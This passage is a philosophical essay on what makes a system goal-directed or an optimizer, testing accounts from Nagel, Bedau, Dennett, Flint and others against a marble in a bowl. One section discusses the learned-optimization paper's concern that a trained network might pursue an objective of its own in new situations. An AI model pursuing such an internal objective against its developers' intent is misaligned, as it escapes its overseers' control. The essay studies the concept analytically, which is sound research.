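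Bedau's examples include a frictionless pendulum, whose steady state is regular swinging. This example is doubtful because a nudged pendulum keeps its new swing, just as Flint's satellite keeps its new orbit. The pendulum fits the theory only if any regular swing counts as the target, and then the nudge never moved it away from its target.

Nagel didn't want to count the marble as goal-directed, because nearly every process would then qualify and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that if persistent and plastic behaviour were enough, we would assign the wrong goals to faulty systems. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 °C has a bent part and keeps the room at 25 °C. Its behaviour is persistent and plastic with respect to 25 °C, so we would have to say that 25 °C is its goal and that it is working perfectly.

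Another response is that a persistent and plastic system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. Bedau rejects this because it implies that nothing had a goal before there were people. There are also probably living things that nobody will ever discover, and they have goals without anyone's interest. And someone can care a great deal about whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble and bowl a goal.

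*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* defends a related view for a different reason. It starts from the goals we attribute to complex agents to predict them. A goal can help someone predict a system without mattering to anyone, so Bedau's example of a person who cares about a marble isn't an objection to this version.

### The steam engine's governor

Nagel's remedy was a third condition, that the variables controlling the system must be independent. Any value of one must be compatible, within limits, with any value of the others at the same moment. Patrick Suppes (1980), reviewing Nagel's *Teleology Revisited*, thought the condition reasonable, while Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls it "somewhat obscure".

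The marble seems to fail the theory's test for goal-directedness. When the 10 g ball from the earlier example is 5 cm from the centre, the bowl pushes it back with a force of about 0.1 newtons, and the force can't have any other value at that distance.

Nagel's example of a system that passes is a steam engine with a Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with the engine. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. If it slows too much, the arms drop and let in more steam. No known law of nature ties the engine's speed to the position of the arms, so when the governor is disconnected, any speed can occur with any arm position. They vary together only because someone has connected them. Nagel says that if the connection were itself a law of nature, we could no longer describe the system as goal-directed.

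Whether a system counts as goal-directed can therefore depend on what scientists know. Nagel accepted that a pendulum might well have counted as goal-directed before Newton. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes an earlier passage in which Nagel notes that people once thought falling bodies and rising smoke had goals. Nagel left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis, and Suppes reads his reliance on known laws as an honest admission about the state of science.

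Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, uses this against Nagel. Suppose biologists discover a law that predicts the movements of food-seeking microbes almost perfectly. The microbes would then seem more like falling rocks, but they would behave as before, and it would be odd to conclude that they had never been seeking food. This is a good objection to any test based on the laws we know, but it doesn't affect a test based on the laws that actually exist, although nobody could be sure of the result of such a test.

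### Rubber bands, balloons and magnets

Nagel didn't make clear which variables have to be independent, so Bedau tried six ways of completing the condition.

Suppose any two independent variables are enough to make a system goal-directed. The marble and the simple pendulum still fail this test. But a pendulum passes if its bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature, since gravity doesn't determine the temperature. A pendulum hanging from a drifting balloon also passes, because gravity weakens as the balloon rises, by about 0.3% at 10 km. Both pendulums still come to rest with the bob straight down, and changing a pendulum's length or height doesn't give it a goal. Nearly all real pendulums pass, as does a marble in a bowl rocking on a pond.

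The air temperature doesn't pull the bob back, so perhaps the system needs at least two independent restoring forces. The kidneys and muscles meet this requirement, but so does a pendulum with a steel bob hanging above a magnet, because gravity and the magnet both pull the bob back to the middle. A defender of Nagel could object that the two pulls aren't independent, since the bob's position fixes both. But the amount of water in the blood governs both the kidneys and the muscles, so if they count as independent, gravity and the magnet do too.

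The condition could require restoring forces to be coordinated, which would exclude the magnetic pendulum because gravity and the magnet don't work together. But Bedau says this would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the blood. His objection depends on Nagel's simplified biology. In a real mammal, the brain detects how concentrated the blood is and controls the kidneys through a hormone, so the parts are better coordinated than Nagel's example suggests. Bedau adds that some complicated equilibrium systems are coordinated in the required way but have no goals.

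One version of the condition requires disturbances to be independent of the forces that correct them. The marble fails this version because where a push leaves it determines how hard the bowl pushes back, but so do systems with goals. A thermostat would be useless if its heating didn't depend on how far the room had cooled. Persistence requires corrections to match disturbances, so no persistent system can meet this version of the condition.

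In reply to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, Nagel made an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. The governor qualifies because its linkage connects the steam to the speed, but Nagel attributed the match in the marble's case to natural law. Bedau countered that if you shatter the bowl or slice off its sides, the marble stops coming back, so its return also depends on how the system is put together. He is right, because no law of nature requires a marble 5 cm from the middle of a surface to roll inwards. It stays where it is on a flat tray and rolls away on an upturned bowl.

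### The absurd pendulum

In the last version, the philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggested that the causal link between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. Guided missiles and woodpeckers meet this condition, while marbles and ordinary pendulums do not.

To show that complexity isn't enough to make a system goal-directed, Bedau describes a pendulum that gets steadily more absurd but never acquires a goal. It hangs from a balloon by a rubber band, with a steel bob above an electromagnet. He attaches it to the bob of another pendulum and puts the whole apparatus in a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet. The temperature of the chamber, and therefore the length of the rubber band, depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge.

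This is the least convincing of his counterexamples. Van Gulick's condition concerns the link between disturbance and correction, and the waterfall and the traffic don't make that link any less direct. They complicate the apparatus, but if someone pushes the bob aside, the magnet still pulls it straight back.

A better counterexample would be a garden gate that a hanging weight pulls shut by a rope running over ten pulleys. Opening the gate raises the weight, so a long chain of parts connects the push to the pull that corrects it, but the gate no more has a goal than the marble does. It is harder to deny that a gate has a goal if a sensor detects when it is open and a motor closes it. Bedau says in a note that accounts based on internal features such as negative feedback lead to similar conclusions, but none of his six conditions requires a sensor. Tugby thinks a feedback requirement clearly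 excludes the marble and the pendulum.

### A marble that does some good

Bedau himself argues that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl needn't do anyone any good. A woodpecker, by contrast, benefits from finding grubs, and people benefit from a steam engine that runs at a steady speed. Bedau presents this kind of value as necessary but not sufficient for having a goal.

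He tests the idea by adding value without changing how the marble moves. He imagines a creature with a balance organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The creature keeps its balance by keeping the object at the bottom. He also imagines people who put a marble in a bowl on a flat surface to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases, he says, the marble and bowl acquire a function and become part of a goal-directed system, although they work exactly as before.

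Real animals have organs much like the one he imagines. A shrimp has small sacs containing grains of sand, and it senses which way is down from the grains pressing on sensitive hairs. It loses the grains when it moults and replaces them with new ones. In 1893 the physiologist Alois Kreidl gave moulting shrimps iron filings instead of sand. When he held a magnet above them, they turned upside down.

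The filings simply moved under the forces acting on them, as a marble does, while the shrimps were trying to stay upright and got it wrong. So adding a user changes the larger system, which is consistent with Bedau's statement that the marble and bowl become "at least parts" of goal-directed systems. The marble itself acquires a function, which isn't the same as a goal. Tugby makes this distinction with coat pegs and fridge magnets, which have functions when people use them but are too simple to have goals of their own.

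Bedau argues that the benefit to the shrimp or the human user makes the difference, rather than their extra complexity, because a marble-like system could be part of a complicated solar system, with many moons and comets, without anything there having a goal. But shrimps and people differ from that solar system in two ways, since they can benefit and they already have goals. To separate the two, we would need something that can benefit but has no goals. Bedau thinks plants have interests, but most people who accept that would also say that plants have goals.

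### Whose good?

Bedau says that something can be good for a thing only if the thing has interests of its own, regardless of what anyone else wants from it. Water is good for a plant because it promotes the plant's health. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but the water isn't good for the whirlpool, which can't be better or worse off. By this account, a process that sustains something doesn't necessarily benefit it, so Deacon and García-Valdecasas would have to show that their autogen is more like the plant than the whirlpool.

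If the plant's interests depend on its natural goals, the account is circular. Bedau answers that there are other theories of interests, and that two ideas can explain each other and still be informative. The theory as a whole may be informative in that way, but it wouldn't help anyone decide a disputed case like the autogen.

Some goals also seem to benefit nobody. Bedau addresses some of these in a note, saying that a goal-directed system needn't actually be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended it to be. This covers a person who goes out to buy a worthless medicine. But he then has to explain why a mistaken belief in a marble's value could be enough to make it goal-directed when caring about where it ends up isn't.

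Machines are a harder case. Tugby reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener, in their 1950 paper, thought a machine's goal could differ from its designer's intention, as when a weapon persistently goes after the wrong targets. A torpedo with a wiring fault, for example, might home in on whales. It would turn whenever the whale turned, even though nobody intended this, benefits from it or thinks it valuable. Bedau could say that the torpedo's goal is still to hit ships and that it is malfunctioning. That is a sensible account of what the torpedo is for, but to predict where it will go next, we have to treat the whale as its target. Value seems to matter more for what a system should be doing than for what it is doing.

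### Barely teleological

Some recent philosophers are willing to accept that the marble is goal-directed. Tugby wonders why Nagel, who thought goal-directedness came in degrees, didn't say that the marble has a little of it and a homing missile a lot. He leaves the question to his readers, since he doubts that arguments based on intuitions about examples can settle much.

Babcock accepts the ball as teleological, but "just barely". He relies on the biologist Daniel McShea's field theory, which *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) explains in detail. A field is a physical structure that surrounds smaller things and guides them, as dissolved food spreading through water guides a bacterium that would otherwise have no direction to follow. Gravity guides the ball in the same way, with help from the curve of the bowl. For Babcock and McShea, persistence and plasticity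 are signs of a goal-directed system but don't define one.

Field theory gives a reason to treat the ball and the gas differently. As in the Ehrenfest model, nothing steers the molecules of a spreading gas towards the emptier side. Babcock and McShea describe the helium atoms in a drifting balloon as free to move anywhere inside it. So if goals require a guiding field, the ball may have a goal, but the gas apparently doesn't.

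The theory has more trouble with how goal-directed something is. Babcock ranks the ball above a falling rock because the ball can stray from its path and return, while the rock goes almost straight down. He ranks living things higher still. But Lee and McShea give higher scores to things that move more directly towards their goals. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance something is to move towards its goal after a disturbance, and plasticity by comparing the length of its path with the direct path that something perfectly goal-directed would take.

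Lee and McShea tried their two measures on bacteria swimming towards a chemical and on a person following a heat gradient. They don't offer a cut-off, and they designed the measures for things people already agree have goals. A ball in a round bowl of syrup would get a perfect score on both measures, because it always creeps straight towards the centre. A bacterium does worse because it keeps tumbling into random new directions between straight runs. The ball's straight path would put it near the bottom of Babcock's scale.

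### The salmon and the dry stream

The marble is one of Okasha's reasons for thinking that attempts to define goals by behaviour have failed. Another is that an animal can have a goal it can't reach, and its behaviour may not show what the goal is. A salmon, for example, can head for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. A marble stuck in a dent doesn't raise this problem, because nothing about the marble makes the dent a failure to reach the bottom rather than another place to stop.

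Other philosophers deal with failure by requiring the system to contain a representation of its goal. According to Tugby, Frederick Adams treats a thermostat's dial position as a representation of the target temperature. The dial still shows 20 °C if the heating breaks down and the room never reaches that temperature. Tugby doubts that a device as simple as a thermostat can literally represent anything.

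Okasha is more optimistic about representations, which needn't be conscious. A system might represent its goal, compare that representation with its present state, and change its state accordingly. Requiring this would exclude the marble, because nothing in the bowl compares the marble's position with the lowest point, even if that point is taken to represent the goal. But the requirement could also exclude a tadpole growing into a frog, unless the tadpole's genes represent the frog, which is controversial.

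If no such internal feature unites the standard examples, Okasha thinks we should conclude that they don't form a natural kind. People may group a tadpole, a salmon and a thermostat together only because all three remind them of someone trying to do something. The marble would then be left out because it reminds few people of that.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, use attractors to describe goals, but only temporary ones within a system that maintains itself. They argue that genuine goal-directed behaviour must start in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances, and end meaningfully, for example when the system registers success or gives up. The marble compensates for disturbances, but its movement doesn't start in relation to a goal or end meaningfully. Its attractor isn't temporary either, because the marble returns to the bottom every time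 someone moves it, whereas a thirsty person stops trying to drink after having enough water.

### From goals to optimization

Flint doesn't say that the marble and bowl have a goal, so he and Bedau can both be right. Their views would conflict only if we added the claim that the marble must have a goal because it belongs to an optimizing system.

Bedau's pendulums are also relevant to optimization. The magnetic pendulum has two restoring forces, so a definition of optimization that excludes the marble by requiring two such forces still includes the pendulum. That is a counterexample only if people agree that the pendulum doesn't belong. Most people agree that a pendulum has no goal, but Flint would call it part of an optimizing system, and engineers who train neural networks with the heavy-ball method might not object.

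The value condition is harder to transfer, because most people would say that a forgotten run of gradient descent was optimizing, even though its answer benefits nobody.

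## Requiring search, learning or sensitivity to consequences

Anyone who counts a forgotten run of gradient descent as optimization must be using a criterion other than its benefits. Several writers look instead at how a system reaches its end state, asking whether it searches, learns, or responds to the consequences of what it does.

### Looking through the options

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score well on an objective function represented inside the system. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on where it ends up. The paper's example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap, which holds water in because a person optimized it by looking through possible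 designs and picking one that worked.

The ball seems to clearly fail the search requirement. The slope at its current position moves it, and nothing in the bowl scores that position or considers another.

Like the ball, which has one position at a time, Flint's program for √2 holds one estimate at a time and never compares two. Hubinger and colleagues count machine-learning algorithms as optimizers, and most of those use gradient descent, so their definition cannot require comparing options side by side. It would have to exclude the ball by requiring an explicit objective, but it is unclear what counts as one. Flint's program uses only the slope formula, 4x(x² − 2), so a programmer could leave the objective itself out of the code. The bowl's height at each point determines the ball's potential energy there, so someone could argue that the bowl's shape represents the objective. The best reply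 is probably that the shape isn't a representation because no other part of the system reads it the way a processor reads a formula from memory.

The definition also excludes many things other than the ball. Plants don't meet it, because they follow responses that evolution selected beforehand. It also excludes a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses from a short list of rules, but includes one that makes the same moves by looking ahead.

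That would be an odd result for a general account of optimization, but Hubinger and colleagues had a narrower purpose. They wanted to know when a trained network might pursue an objective of its own in unfamiliar situations, and they use a simple model to argue that varied tasks favour search. Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits of optimization. Divided among ready-made responses to 100 kinds of situation, that is 10 bits each. If training instead uses 400 bits to build a searcher that adds 20 bits in each kind of situation, the remaining 600 bits add 6 more to each, for a total of 26. With only ten kinds of situation, ready-made responses get 100 bits each, compared with 80 when training builds the searcher.

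A bowl brings a marble to rest in one place. If the marble had to end up somewhere different every day, someone would have to keep moving the bowl. This inflexibility gives AI researchers a good reason to care about search, but it doesn't show that "optimization" means search. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives they worry about, and that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

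### The one-step solver

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a counterexample to both Flint's definition and the search definition. A program receives a convex function, one shaped like a bowl, and solves for the point where the slope is zero, much like the school-algebra method for √2. Given x² − 6x + 11, it computes the slope 2x − 6, sets it to zero and returns 3. It doesn't try other values or improve on a first guess. Yet it takes an explicit objective and returns the best possible answer, which is what computer scientists ordinarily mean by optimization.

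Flint replied that practical software rarely works like this. Even the quadratic formula needs a square root, which computers usually find by repeated approximation. Wentworth answered that such a loop solves only a subproblem, because it approximates a square root rather than the requested minimum. Flint accepted that his definition doesn't match common usage here, and said he was mainly interested in processes that keep driving the world towards a target when something disturbs them.

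Another reader thought the solver fitted Flint's definition because the memory slot for the answer could hold any number before the program runs and holds the right one afterwards. But a program that always prints 7 also overwrites whatever was in its slot, and the reader accepted that almost every program would qualify by this reasoning. Wentworth's solver surely has a better claim to being an optimizer than a program that always prints 7.

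The search definition excludes both the solver, which has an explicit objective but doesn't approach its target gradually, and the ball, which approaches gradually but has no explicit objective. Including the solver because it gives the right answer for any convex function would also mean including the ball, since the ball finds the bottom of any smooth bowl.

### Bacteria, vacuum bubbles and a warming planet

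Vanessa Kosoy's criticism of Flint's essay centers on the ability to cope with many different worlds. In her view, agency is optimization plus learning. An optimizing system steers one particular world towards an outcome, while an agent can steer any world in a class without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

Suppose a gambler faces two slot machines. One pays out on 90% of pulls and the other on 10%, but the gambler doesn't know which is which. Always playing the left machine wins 90% of the time if it is the better machine and 10% if it is the worse one, for an average of 50%. A gambler who stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss wins 82% of the time in the long run, whichever machine is better. This strategy only requires remembering the last machine and the last result.

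Kosoy gives examples of optimization without learning that are much more dangerous than a marble. Bacteria in a pandemic optimize for infection, she says, and runaway global warming optimizes for a higher temperature. Her third example is a particle accelerator accident. If empty space isn't in its lowest possible energy state, such an accident might create a bubble of lower-energy space that would expand and destroy whatever it reached. Describing the danger from AI simply as a danger from optimization groups it with all of these, although they call for very different precautions.

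She still calls such cases "optimization" and denies only that the systems involved are agents, so she does not disagree with Flint about the ball. Her learning condition would be a poor test for optimization anyway, because the √2 program optimizes but does the same thing on its thousandth run as on its first.

The condition has to be applied carefully as a test for agency. A ball reaches the lowest point in a whole class of bowls without being set up for any particular one, but experience does not change how it rolls. A marble released twice from the same spot between two hollows will roll into the same hollow both times, whatever the consequences of the first roll.

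But some passive processes do carry over the effects of their past. A stream that can run down either of two gullies may wear away the steeper one faster, until nearly all the water takes that quicker route, even though nobody knew beforehand which one it was. Bacteria are a doubtful example of something that doesn't learn, because a population can evolve resistance to a drug that none of its ancestors ever met. If we define learning strictly enough to exclude the stream, we may also have to exclude the gambler, whose method is also very simple.

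Touchette and Lloyd's bound concerns the use of information about a system's present state, which is different from learning about the world. A thermostat uses the current temperature of a room to control the heater, but it doesn't learn how the heater affects the temperature.

### "Because it tends to"

In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a condition that turns on consequences. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, traces the idea to Charles Taylor's work in the 1960s and states it in two clauses. Behaviour B occurs for the sake of a goal G if

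1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Suppose a ball starts on the right side of a bowl and rolls left. Rolling left tends to take it to the bottom, so it satisfies clause 1. To check clause 2, someone can cut a hole in the bowl between the ball and the bottom, leaving the surface under the ball intact. Rolling left no longer leads to the bottom, but the ball still starts rolling left exactly as before and drops through the hole. It rolls left because of the slope beneath it, not because of where rolling left leads. By contrast, a person walking to the bottom of a quarry would look for another way down if they heard that the path had collapsed.

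The gas fails for the same reason. In a thin gas, a molecule that reaches a gap in a partition goes through whether the chamber on the other side is empty or full.

Koons argues that clause 2 does not require the future to cause the past, because the cause is a standing fact about what B tends to do, not the later event. The philosopher Ruth Millikan preferred to say that B occurs now because earlier instances of B brought about G. Her version excludes the ball even more clearly, since the ball's earlier descents do not affect this one. But Koons points out that it also implies that a new adaptation has no function the first time it appears.

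Wright's condition may also be too narrow. Nissen (1983), in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, objects that it can't account for some behaviour aimed at impossible goals. An alchemist who heats lead to make gold surely has a goal, but heating lead doesn't tend to produce gold, so the alchemist fails clause 1.

Some passive processes meet the requirement of sensitivity to consequences, which is a more awkward problem for anyone hoping to exclude them. Koons describes ice that keeps a crack in a rock open. The ice is there partly because the crack is open, so it is there because it tends to keep the crack open. Fast water in a channel likewise prevents silt from settling and slowing the water down. Koons thinks that any stable arrangement maintained by feedback will meet the requirement in this way. Even a heavy ball on a soft mattress can meet it. The ball's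 weight makes a hollow that stops it from rolling off, so the ball stays where it is because staying there keeps the hollow in place.

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield would exclude these cases by requiring that the result also contribute to an organism's welfare, which is close to Bedau's value condition. Koons tries to explain welfare without assuming it. On his account, the many functions of a living thing mostly support one another, and this harmony helps explain why things of its kind exist. The ice in the crack has only one function of Wright's sort, so it has no others for that function to support.

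### Pinning down the ball

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns a similar idea into an experiment, defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe works as well as one chosen for the job, but it isn't an agent under this definition because its size would be the same if the pipe were wider.

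Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, it gets the cheese 30% of the time. Suppose someone makes the floor so slippery that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. Choosing left now gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing right 30%, so a mouse that has had time to discover the change will switch to left.

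A mouse that adjusts its choice when the cheese moves isn't necessarily responding for the sake of the cheese. To test this, the experimenter also has to disconnect the action from its effects, for example by having the mouse land on a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse was responding for the sake of the cheese, it should stop adjusting its choice to the cheese's location. If it keeps adjusting, something other than the consequences must explain the response.

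The disconnection matters when a bowl is reshaped. Here the action is the slope's sideways push on the ball, and the consequence is where the ball comes to rest. Suppose the ball lies 5 cm to the right of the lowest point, so the slope pushes it left. If someone reshapes the bowl so that the lowest point is 5 cm to the right of the ball, the push reverses and the ball rolls right. It looks as if the ball has adapted to its target's new position.

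But if a pin holds the ball in place, reshaping the bowl again still reverses the push on it, even though the push can't move the ball. The response doesn't depend on whether the push has any effect, so the ball isn't an agent by this test.

A pinned mouse might also keep straining towards the cheese. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that agents know about every change the experimenter makes, choose the best response and never change their behaviour without a reason. Real animals don't always meet these conditions, so the test works better as a definition than as a laboratory procedure.

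By this criterion, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on as the room gets colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about a policy that a computer has learned by trial and error. The training process adapts, but the policy generally doesn't once training stops and the policy is fixed.

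A bowl and its maker, taken together, also pass the test of sensitivity to consequences. If marbles floated upwards, a potter who wanted to keep them together would have made a dome instead. An identical hollow worn into a rock by rain does not pass, even with its whole history included, although marbles behave the same way in it as in the bowl.

The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. In a labyrinth toy, a player tilts a board to steer a ball past holes. If the model omits the player's decisions, the method can wrongly label the ball's motion, or anything else those decisions directly affect, as a decision. The error still shows that someone is steering the ball.

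The √2 program fails the test if we consider it without its programmer. If a fault made the computer add when it should subtract, the estimate would move away from √2 and the program would not correct the error. So the test picks out agents and excludes some ordinary optimization.

### The lectern at the centre of the world

We can often predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981), he applies it to the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. But these beliefs and desires add no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern wouldn't move and Dennett chose them to fit.

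A marble is a slightly better case. Someone who has never heard of energy will correctly predict where it stops in smooth bowls of many shapes by imagining that it wants to be at the lowest point. Dennett gives a similar example, in which an electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best one. Thinking of lightning this way helped the electrician protect a water pump.

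Assuming that a marble wants to reach the bottom of a bowl gives the wrong prediction if the bowl has a dent partway down. A person who wanted to reach the bottom would climb out of the dent, but the marble stays in it. Saying that the marble only wants to go downhill from wherever it is adds nothing to the rule that it rolls downhill. For a gas, assuming a desire for evenness predicts less well than counting the possible arrangements of molecules. Counting predicts that, out of 100 molecules, the number in the left half of the container will vary between about 40 and 60, while a desire for evenness gives no reason for it to vary.

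Dennett thinks that even a perfect physicist would miss something by dispensing with people's desires in the same way. He imagines Martians who can predict everything humans do from the motions of particles. They foresee how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he phones in an order for 500 shares, but they miss that countless other finger movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett thinks this pattern is real, and that only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires can describe it. Whether the strategy works is therefore an objective matter, even though people are free to use it or not.

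Many paths through the bowl end at the same point, and a Martian who followed one path at a time would miss that pattern. But the Martian could describe the whole pattern by saying that friction removes energy until the ball comes to rest at a level spot. This description doesn't mention a desire, and it also covers a ball that stops in a dent. That is a better reason to deny that the ball has a goal than the fact that physics can predict its path.

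### Stones and black holes

Some recent measures of goal-directedness quantify Dennett's idea. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* examines a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system by how well we can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimizes a given utility function. Suppose a mouse in a maze comes to five junctions and turns towards the cheese at each one. Treating each turn as a coin toss would give that sequence a probability of 1 in 32, while assuming that the mouse wanted the cheese would give it a probability close to 1, a gain of about 5 bits. If the mouse wandered at random, there would be no gain.

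The paper then considers passive cases. If a stone replaces the mouse, it can't move, so it behaves just as a stone that wanted cheese would. MacDermott and colleagues may already have dealt with this, because they prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it has no effect on. In a harder case, the mouse remains but a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse will end up in it whichever way it turns. Random turns then work as well as any others, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we set up the model.

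A bowl is like the black hole in that every route leads to the bottom. If we treat the ball as choosing between routes, every choice is equally good and the gain is 0. But if we treat each small movement as a choice between uphill and downhill, a ball in syrup chooses downhill every time and scores 10 bits after ten movements. Both scores use a coin toss as the baseline. Following Dennett's argument about the lectern, we could instead compare the explanation that uses a goal with the best one that doesn't. For the ball, the best one is the equation of motion, which predicts every movement, as no equation we have does for a mouse. The ball's gain is therefore 0 however we divide up the choices.

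*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures how fully a system uses its abilities. A score of 0 means the system does no better than random behaviour, and 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow. In one task, a language model has to build a tall tower from blocks whose heights it must measure. If random choices would give a tower of 20 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 40 cm, and it builds one of 35 cm, it scores 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its tower is as tall as its measuring skill allows.

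This measure applies to systems that receive a task as part of their input, so it assumes a kind of retargetability that the ball doesn't have. The ball's score would also be undefined. The ball can move in only one way from any given start, so its actual, best and random performance are all the same, which makes the score zero divided by zero.
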